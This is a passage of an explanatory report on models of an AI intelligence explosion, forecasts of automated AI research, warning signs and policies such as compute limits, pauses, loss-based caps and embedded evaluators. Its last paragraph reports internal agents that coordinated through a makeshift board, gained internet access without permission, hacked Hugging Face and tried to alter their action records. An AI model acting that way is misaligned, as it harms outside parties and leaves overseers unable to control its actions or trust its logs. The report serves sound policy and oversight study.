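|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year | about 60% | 60% |
| 3 years in 4 months | about 40% | 21% |
| 10 years in 1 year | about 20% | 17% |
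| 10 years in 4 months | about 10% | 0% |

Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of recent progress, so three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress. Fitting that into one year at a constant pace requires an initial speed-up of at least 6, and about 60 per cent of their range for that speed-up is higher. The one-year results depend mainly on the initial speed-up, which they estimated partly from surveys of AI researchers. The feedback loop makes little difference over one year, because simulations that accelerate roughly balance those that slow down, but it matters much more over four months.

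The same calculation gives a warning time for someone who notices only when AI research is fully automated. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that getting from that point to a superintelligent AI researcher requires six years of progress at the recent pace. If progress doesn't accelerate further after the initial speed-up, this would take 18 months with the median speed-up, six years with the lowest in their range, and four and a half months with the highest.

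Ten years of progress in one year is plausible only if the limits of software are more than ten orders of magnitude away and r stays high until software is close to them. Davidson and Houlden think thirty years in one is out of reach without a major new approach to AI. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between researchers and compute, and they are especially unsure about the limits of software. The broad result held in two variants, one where companies have to retrain models from scratch and one where AI gradually speeds up research before it can do all of it.

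### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027. In the group's later three-stage model, AI automates coding, then automates "research taste" (judgement about which experiments to run), and finally drives an intelligence explosion.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines its first milestone, the Automated Coder, as an AI that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using for coding. The next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

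The forecast dates have moved a long way in both directions. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), changes to the model after *AI 2027* pushed the date for full automation of coding back by roughly three to five years, more than new evidence had. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

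The instability arose partly because the model originally used METR's time horizon to set how much AI progress the Automated Coder required. Nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. In August the group added an alternative based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. It subtracts 1 from the speed-up, so engineers working at 1.5 times their old speed count as 0.5, and extrapolates the doubling time of the result.

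METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

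The update used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic staff's reported productivity gains keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates keeps rising | late 2027 |
| Each ECI point keeps adding more to research productivity than the last | July or December 2027 |
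| Full model, using only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The warning time is between about three months and a year and a half, counting from the update's publication on 10 November. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them use data from the same company. The earliest date comes from runs that had been very unlikely under the model, and those runs may be a poor guide if the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

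One more data point also changes the forecast. When the group kept only runs that had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well, the forecast moved later, because most runs that reached 1.7 in November were accelerating even faster than these. But the two readings fit very different futures. The speed-up will be 2.7 in November 2027 if it keeps rising by 0.5 every six months, but 9.6 if the part above 1 keeps multiplying by 3.5 over the same interval.

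METR's own uncertainty is just as important. METR would not be surprised if overall progress at Anthropic were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80 per cent of that increase, it would have sped up progress by a factor of only 1.24, hardly more than the figure for May, and most of the reason for the new dates would disappear.

The group's earlier check on *AI 2027* shows that a forecast can look too fast shortly before it looks too slow. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the takeoff would have come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Yet the group calculated that, by November, AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Benchmark scores measure AI's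 progress so far, and they can lag behind a forecast while the feedback loop is ahead of it.

### Forecasters who changed their minds

Other forecasters also expected a slower start. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, how AI might speed up its own development. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that AI progress would run at three times its earlier rate by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Progress at one company has since reached about twice its earlier rate, which is half the increase the question asked about, and 2029 is still years away. This doesn't refute either group, because both thought the speedup was possible, and 18 people are a very small sample.

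Dwarkesh Patel took about three months to change his forecast for superintelligence. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was at least most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He thinks superintelligence could follow as early as 2027.

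Besides METR's assessment, Patel cites records of how companies use AI. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used internal coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures measure how much companies rely on AI rather than how much faster their research goes, so they are weaker evidence of acceleration than a change in the pace of progress. But they might give earlier warning, because companies have to use AI heavily before it can speed up their research much.

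There was a warning of this kind in mathematics, but observers could discount it. Patel recalls that when AI began to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, people could reply that nobody had seriously tried those problems or that a similar solution had already been published. Those explanations did not apply when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem a few months later, but by then AI had already reached the level people were watching for.

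### Whether anyone recognises the warning

AI companies try to avoid this by committing in advance to what will count as a warning. Anthropic's policy from July 2026 sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the company has crossed it when two conditions hold. Its overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI's automation of research must also plausibly be the cause, rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

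People disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In August Anthropic thought that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, although Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought the company had already passed it. METR, which had seen the private version of the August risk report and other internal data, thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

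METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. An early-warning threshold should work this way, because it is meant to come before the danger. But METR published its review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the review covers. In that time, a company progressing at twice its old pace would make progress that used to take more than seven months.

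The threshold is hard to apply because the current estimate is close to it. METR estimates 1.9 times the old pace, with an interval that starts at 1.5. If a company waited until the bottom of such an interval passed 2, its central estimate would have to reach about 2.5. Averaging over time delays the signal further. If the pace rose steadily from the old pace to three times that over a year, the average for the year would be twice the old pace. A company that used a full year of data would therefore measure itself at the threshold when its actual pace had already tripled.

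The definition can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since its previous report. Revising a threshold may improve it, but makes a company's progress toward it harder to track from one report to the next.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence, and judged the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

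The models had become too capable for the tests that might have answered the question, so the judgement rested largely on a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the survey covered 16 people. With a sample that small, even a unanimous "no" would be compatible with 17 per cent of all staff thinking "yes".

Tests also lose their value as warnings when they become too easy for the models. In the suite METR used for Claude Mythos Preview, only five of 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. In June, METR (2026) tested that model's successor, Mythos 5, on 38 of the hardest software tasks METR had and could not establish an upper limit on its ability. METR judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend, based on the results and a little extra evidence from Anthropic. But without an upper limit, the results can't rule out a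 jump well above the trend.

Some forecasters also missed published signs. METR's finding surprised many forecasters, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks earlier. He thinks people who changed their forecasts sharply in November had underrated what the companies were already telling them.

### The delay between internal and public models

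Outsiders usually see an AI model only after the company has used it internally, sometimes for months. Without data on unreleased models, they can miss a change in the trend, as happened with Anthropic's models in 2026.

A constant delay does more harm as the growth rate rises. Suppose public models are four months behind internal ones on the example hyperbola. When public models reach level 100, an outsider would calculate that five years remained, and the delay would have used up only 7 per cent of that time. When public models reach level 1 million, the outsider would expect nine and a half more months, but only five and a half would be left. On an exponential, the same delay always shortens the warning by four months, and public models always have the same fraction of the internal models' ability.

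Publication adds to the delay. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in February 2026, and the company published the record nine months later. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because nobody can see a new trend until several models have followed it. But at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon METR measures grows five- to sixfold in nine months.

The warning times below come from the worked examples and would change with the growth rate, but the ways of being fooled would not:

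| Model | First sign | Time left | Main way of being fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | The percentage growth rate keeps rising | 5.0 years at level 100, 3.1 at 1,000 and 0.8 at 1 million | Judging the time left by how far ability still is from the dangerous level |
| Logistic curve | The percentage growth rate slowly falls | 4.4 years from level 10 to a danger at 40, with a ceiling of 100 | Waiting for yearly gains to shrink, which happens only after half the ceiling |
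| Threshold | The loop's gain, or AI's speed at the tasks it already does, keeps rising | Years if someone measures the right quantity, possibly none if nobody does | Taking steady output for a plateau while people still do the last tasks |

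## Which policies each model favours

Each of the three models contains a few quantities that a government or an AI company could change. The equations show how much each change would matter and when it would come too late.

### Slowing a hyperbola

On a hyperbola, the time left before the blowup is 1/[(m − 1)kA^(m−1)], so halving k doubles it. In the growth equation for automated research, k is proportional to C^a, where C is the compute available. If research output rises with the square root of compute, a is ½, so halving compute cuts k by 29 per cent and lengthens the time left by 41 per cent. Doubling the time left would mean cutting compute by three-quarters. The table applies both changes to the hyperbola in the worked example:

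| Level of A at the time of the change | Time left with no change | Compute halved | k halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 years | 17.7 years | 25 years |
| 100 | 5.0 years | 7.0 years | 10 years |
| 10,000 | 2.0 years | 2.8 years | 4.0 years |
| 1 million | 9.5 months | 13 months | 19 months |

Slowing research, which lowers k, multiplies the remaining time by a fixed factor, so it adds more time the earlier it starts. A pause adds only its own length, whenever it happens. At level 100, halving k adds five years, while a one-year pause adds one. At level 1 million, halving k adds nine and a half months, so a one-year pause adds more time.

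A pause in research gains less time if companies keep buying chips during it. If a company's stock of chips tripled during the pause, research would restart about 1.7 times as fast, and the five years left at level 100 would shrink to 2.9. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

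None of these measures changes m, so the blowup still happens. Keeping people in the research process could change m. In growth theory, m is above 1 only if AI accounts for more than 1/r of research costs, where r is the return to research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9, which put this threshold between 83 and 53 per cent. A legal minimum for human involvement could therefore prevent a blowup in principle, but nobody knows r well enough to say what the minimum should be.

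A mandatory interval between models prevents blowup for any value of r, because blowup in Ord's theorem requires generation times to shrink toward zero. If each model is twice as capable as the last, capability grows fourfold a year with a six-month interval and twofold with a one-year interval. But companies could save up their improvements and release a yearly model containing four doublings, so that capability would grow 16-fold a year in a single jump. Ord lists larger jumps among the dangers of automated research, because society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable AI does. The interval would also have to cover internal models and improvements that need no retraining, since the feedback loop can run through both.

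A speed limit restricts the size of the gains as well as their timing. Ord shows that a cap on percentage growth makes hyperbolic growth exponential, and a cap on the absolute gain makes it linear. Suppose regulators cap growth at about 9 per cent a month, the rate that the example hyperbola reaches at level 100. Going from 100 to 10,000 then takes 4.6 years instead of 3.0, and going from 10,000 to 1 million takes another 4.6 years instead of 1.2. The cap has no effect before level 100, so it is much less burdensome than an early cut in compute. But the growth would be hard to measure, since errors in current estimates of AI ability are far larger than 9 per cent. Regulators would have to average over many months or limit something they can count, such as compute.

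### Holding a loop below its threshold

In the threshold model, small changes in the gain have their largest effect near 1. Cutting the gain from 1.01 to 0.99 turns unlimited growth into growth that stops after a hundredfold multiplication. Cutting it from 1.30 to 1.28 still leaves each cycle's improvement 28 per cent larger than the last. The priority is therefore to measure the gain and act before it reaches 1. If the gain rises by 0.01 every six months and a restriction takes two years to agree and enforce, people have to start work on the restriction when the gain is 0.96.

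Delay is even more harmful at the point where people hand over their last research tasks. In the earlier example, people kept a tenth of the original work while AI became 10,000 times as fast as people at the rest. A rule requiring people to keep that tenth would hold research to about 10 times human speed. If a government acted only after the handover and halved the speed of research, research would still run at 5,000 times human speed. Giving the tasks back to people would restore the old pace but not undo the progress, and a month at 10,000 times human speed equals more than 800 years of human research. A shortage of compute for experiments would make these figures much smaller, but it would matter just as much whether the government acted before or after the handover.

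A target modelled on nuclear reactor control would be less strict than a total gain below 1. Reactor operators let the total gain reach 1 only with the help of delayed neutrons, which gives them time to move the control rods. The AI equivalent would be to let the whole loop, including chip factories, sustain itself, but restrict software research so that it could not sustain itself alone. Growth would then be limited by how fast the industry could build chips.

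### Working with a ceiling

Slowing a logistic curve only postpones its approach to the ceiling, so the height of the ceiling matters more than the growth rate k. Suppose ability starts at 1, initially grows at about 40 per cent a year and becomes dangerous at 100. With a ceiling of 90, it never becomes dangerous, and a slowdown delays the benefits without improving safety. With a ceiling of 180, it passes 100 after 13.5 years. Halving k would double that time, but keeping the ceiling at 90 would prevent the danger.

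Which inputs to limit depends on what sets the ceiling. Ord's possibilities include the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the supply of training data. Each could set a ceiling far below the physical limits of intelligence, and each ceiling would rise with a different kind of progress. Limits on inputs are most practical if hardware sets the ceiling, because governments can count chips and chip factories. Inventing a new kind of algorithm doesn't require a factory, so someone could raise the ceiling that way before any regulator knew about it.

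If AI levels off at a tolerable level, most of the remaining work is adaptation, which takes time even if AI improves slowly. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. They recommend funding medical countermeasures and writing emergency plans for shocks to the labour market, geopolitical instability and loss of control over AI.

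### Reporting and metrics

Governments can't choose well among these measures without data that only AI companies have. Chan, Winter and their co-authors, who include Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, therefore put visibility first, ahead of steering an intelligence explosion and adapting to one. They suggest that policymakers consider making companies report to governments and outside auditors on three subjects:

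- whether an explosion is likely, including how companies divide research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers
- whether one has begun, including what fraction of research contributions AI produces and how fast algorithms improve
- whether people still control the process, including how AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and any incidents involving internal systems

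The paper's argument combines the threshold and hyperbolic models. The paper calculates that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, with no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Ordinary lawmaking could not keep up, so the paper recommends that governments prepare restrictions in advance and activate them as evidence arrives.

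*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for tracking how far AI research has been automated. Some are easy to collect, such as the number of researchers, the division of compute and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of staff. Others take more work, such as how often AI systems subvert instructions. The paper also defines an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap by producing more work than people can review. It could also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and people would have more time to read them.

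These metrics don't depend on any one growth curve, but they are most useful for finding a threshold. For instance, capital's share of spending is related to AI's share of research costs, which helps determine whether growth accelerates. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that no single metric tracks automation perfectly. They would worry more about a combination, such as AI taking part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work. Because much of the data is commercially sensitive, they suggest that companies report it confidentially and that governments publish industry-wide totals.

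Measuring AI progress doesn't by itself limit it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on staff productivity and the use of AI agents, but neither has proposed values that would trigger limits. Anthropic's existing threshold is for its overall pace of progress, which changes later than these figures, so a company that waited for it would have less time to act than one that set limits on the figures themselves.

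Ord would add generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This suggestion comes from the blowup model, but the data would help under the other models too. If generation times stopped falling at three months, regulators would know that a blowup was impossible and could estimate the fastest exponential growth that might occur instead.

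### Limits tied to pretraining loss

OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable AI becomes instead of how fast it improves. As Kaplan summarises it, companies would adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want a similar agreement for superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up.

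A limit on the level of ability can work on any of the three curves, because it doesn't depend on the date. On a hyperbola, ability would rise in steps, each lasting as long as the safety work took. But the proposal assumes that a small fall in loss brings a manageable rise in ability. If a threshold lies between two limits, a company could cross it while obeying the rules. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

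Limits based on loss have an advantage over limits based on compute, because loss also falls when algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a company whose training compute was cut in half could train an equally able model again in less than eight months. Tenobrus, who works at METR, therefore considers loss a better measure than compute alone, though not necessarily the right one for pacing.

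Kaplan mainly objects that a company under a loss limit could keep improving its models by expanding reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure and which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". He adds that the measure is easy to game. For example, a company that chose its own test could pick code that its models predict poorly.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a loss limit. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, ECI scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best such models (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the result applied to the leading companies, a loss limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. On the example hyperbola, that would extend the five years left at level 100 to 9.6 years, with a range from 6.6 to 14. Ivanov doubts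 that the result transfers this directly, partly because companies under a limit would put much more effort into the methods it still allowed.

OpenAI's proposal already allows for other measurements, which is the best reply to Kaplan. Limiting both loss and a broad capability index would make reinforcement learning a less attractive way around the rules. Cotra also supports loss as a natural measure for many kinds of pacing. The lack of enforcement is harder to answer, because OpenAI doesn't name an outside verifier in either of its essays.

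### Outside evaluators and bans

Kaplan's post proposes evaluators who work inside the companies. The September paper by Chan and colleagues suggests that governments could require them, and compares them to the inspectors whom American regulators station at nuclear plants and to the federal agency that supervises banks. Such evaluators matter most in the hyperbolic and threshold models, because they see unreleased AI systems and the pace of internal research months before outsiders do.

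The usefulness of independent evaluators depends on what they may report and who can act on it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for six METR staff. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its redactions left outsiders unable to check much of METR's October assessment. Letting evaluators send the full evidence to a regulator would solve this problem without helping rival companies.

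The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, relies on a ban instead of continuous measurement. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. This fits the threshold model, in which the safe policy is to stop well before the critical point, but the ban works only if the listed traits appear before that point. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress.

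The effect of that narrower ban would depend on how it was defined. AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, so a ban on any AI help would outlaw ordinary practice. If the ban covered only fully automated research, a company could leave people 1 per cent of the work and still do research up to 100 times as fast as with people alone.

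### Whether pacing can work during an explosion

Noah Smith objects in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that pacing fails if progress is explosive. The example hyperbola shows why he might be right. Suppose companies agree to stop, and one of them secretly continues at full speed for six months. Its ability rises by a factor of 1.7 if it starts at level 100, but by a factor of 150 if it starts at level 1 million. The same breach is much more rewarding late in the explosion, and much harder to correct.

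But the objection is weaker against an agreement that begins early or has fast enough inspections. At level 1 million, inspectors who found the breach within a month would limit the gain to a factor of 1.7, the same as for a six-month breach at level 100. Even during an explosion, progress needs large data centres to train and run each new system, and operators can switch these off. A rule that required permission for each step would work however fast the next step was, as long as inspectors could see every step.

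The main gap in this reply is that it doesn't account for improvements that need little compute. If AI could redesign its own tools or training methods on a few ordinary servers, inspectors would have no training run to watch. Pacing would then have to begin before AI could do this.

### The case against restriction

Delaying AI progress also delays its benefits. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to bring some of these benefits, including cures for diseases, forward by years or decades. If AI would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, a two-year delay means 200,000 more people die, whichever growth model is right. The benefit of the delay is much less certain, because it depends on how dangerous AI would have been and on whether people use the extra time well.

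Rivals who don't comply reduce the benefit. If a leading company halves its pace and a rival four months behind does not, the rival catches up after eight months. This holds for an exponential, a hyperbola or a logistic curve, because halving k means the leader takes twice as long to cover the same path. The rival might slow down too if it had been copying the leader. Otherwise, the restriction would soon do little except change who was in front.

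If AI ability grows hyperbolically, the incentive to cheat on agreements to restrict it also grows. A rival four months behind has 72 per cent of the leader's ability when the leader is at level 100, but only 17 per cent when the leader is at level 1 million. Ord warns that this widening gap could make the race winner-take-all. Companies and countries would then find it hardest to hold back at the time when restraint was most important. Supporters of restriction conclude that agreements need verification from the start, and Chan and colleagues recommend preparing the verification tools now.

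Restrictions can also do harm. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government could use badly designed rules to slow research at every company except one it favoured. Rules might hold back safety research, which increasingly relies on the same AI systems, or push developers toward methods that are harder to monitor. Fast progress could lead governments to rush into restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

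### The cost of choosing the wrong model

A policy that suits one model can be useless or expensive under another:

| Policy | If growth is hyperbolic | If there is a threshold | If growth is logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow research early | Buys years | Delays the crossing but may not prevent it | Delays benefits, and adds safety only if the ceiling is above the dangerous level |
| Measure the gain and stop below 1 | Comes too late if the gain is already above 1 | Prevents takeoff | Costs little, because the limit may never take effect |
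| Adapt and wait for growth to level off | Uses up the time left | Mistakes steady output for a plateau until the handover | Works if the ceiling is low enough |

The two largest errors are restricting AI when its growth would have levelled off safely and waiting for it to level off when it is heading for blowup. On a logistic curve with a safe ceiling of 90, halving the growth rate from the start would postpone the halfway point from year 11 to year 22, an enormous loss if AI is as useful as its supporters expect. On the example hyperbola, waiting two years from level 100 would use up 40 per cent of the time left before blowup, while ability rose 13-fold. The first error is easier to correct because a government can lift a restriction once the ceiling becomes clear, while nobody can take back abilities that have already spread. Even so, regulations often outlast the reasons for them.

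A restriction is worthwhile if the probability of an uncontrolled takeoff is above c/(eL), where c is the cost of the restriction, L is the harm from such a takeoff and e is the share of that harm the restriction would prevent. If L is 100, c is 2 and e is 20 per cent, the probability has to be above 10 per cent. If c is 10 instead, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. If c stays at 2 but rivals' defiance cuts e to 5 per cent, the threshold is 40 per cent. People who agree about the growth curve can therefore disagree about policy because they have different views on costs or compliance.

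### Measures that help under all three models

Some measures are worth taking before anyone knows which model is right, because they are cheap or useful for other reasons. One is confidential reporting of generation times, research spending and AI's share of the work. If growth is hyperbolic, the reports would show whether generation times were getting shorter. Near a threshold, they would help regulators estimate the gain and learn which tasks people still did. If growth is logistic, they would show whether each unit of research was producing less.

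Governments could also prepare to pause AI research. Chan and colleagues suggest that they work with data centre operators on ways to pause specific AI research workloads. Preparing costs far less than a pause and shortens the time between a decision to pause and its effect. In the hyperbolic example, a government that could act in a month instead of two years could wait until ability was much closer to the dangerous level, so it would be less likely to stop useful research unnecessarily. The power to pause would need legal safeguards against its use to favour one company.

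Isolated environments for testing AI are worthwhile even without a takeoff. Chan and colleagues describe an incident this year in which roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were working on cybersecurity tests that should have kept them apart. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to alter the records of their actions.
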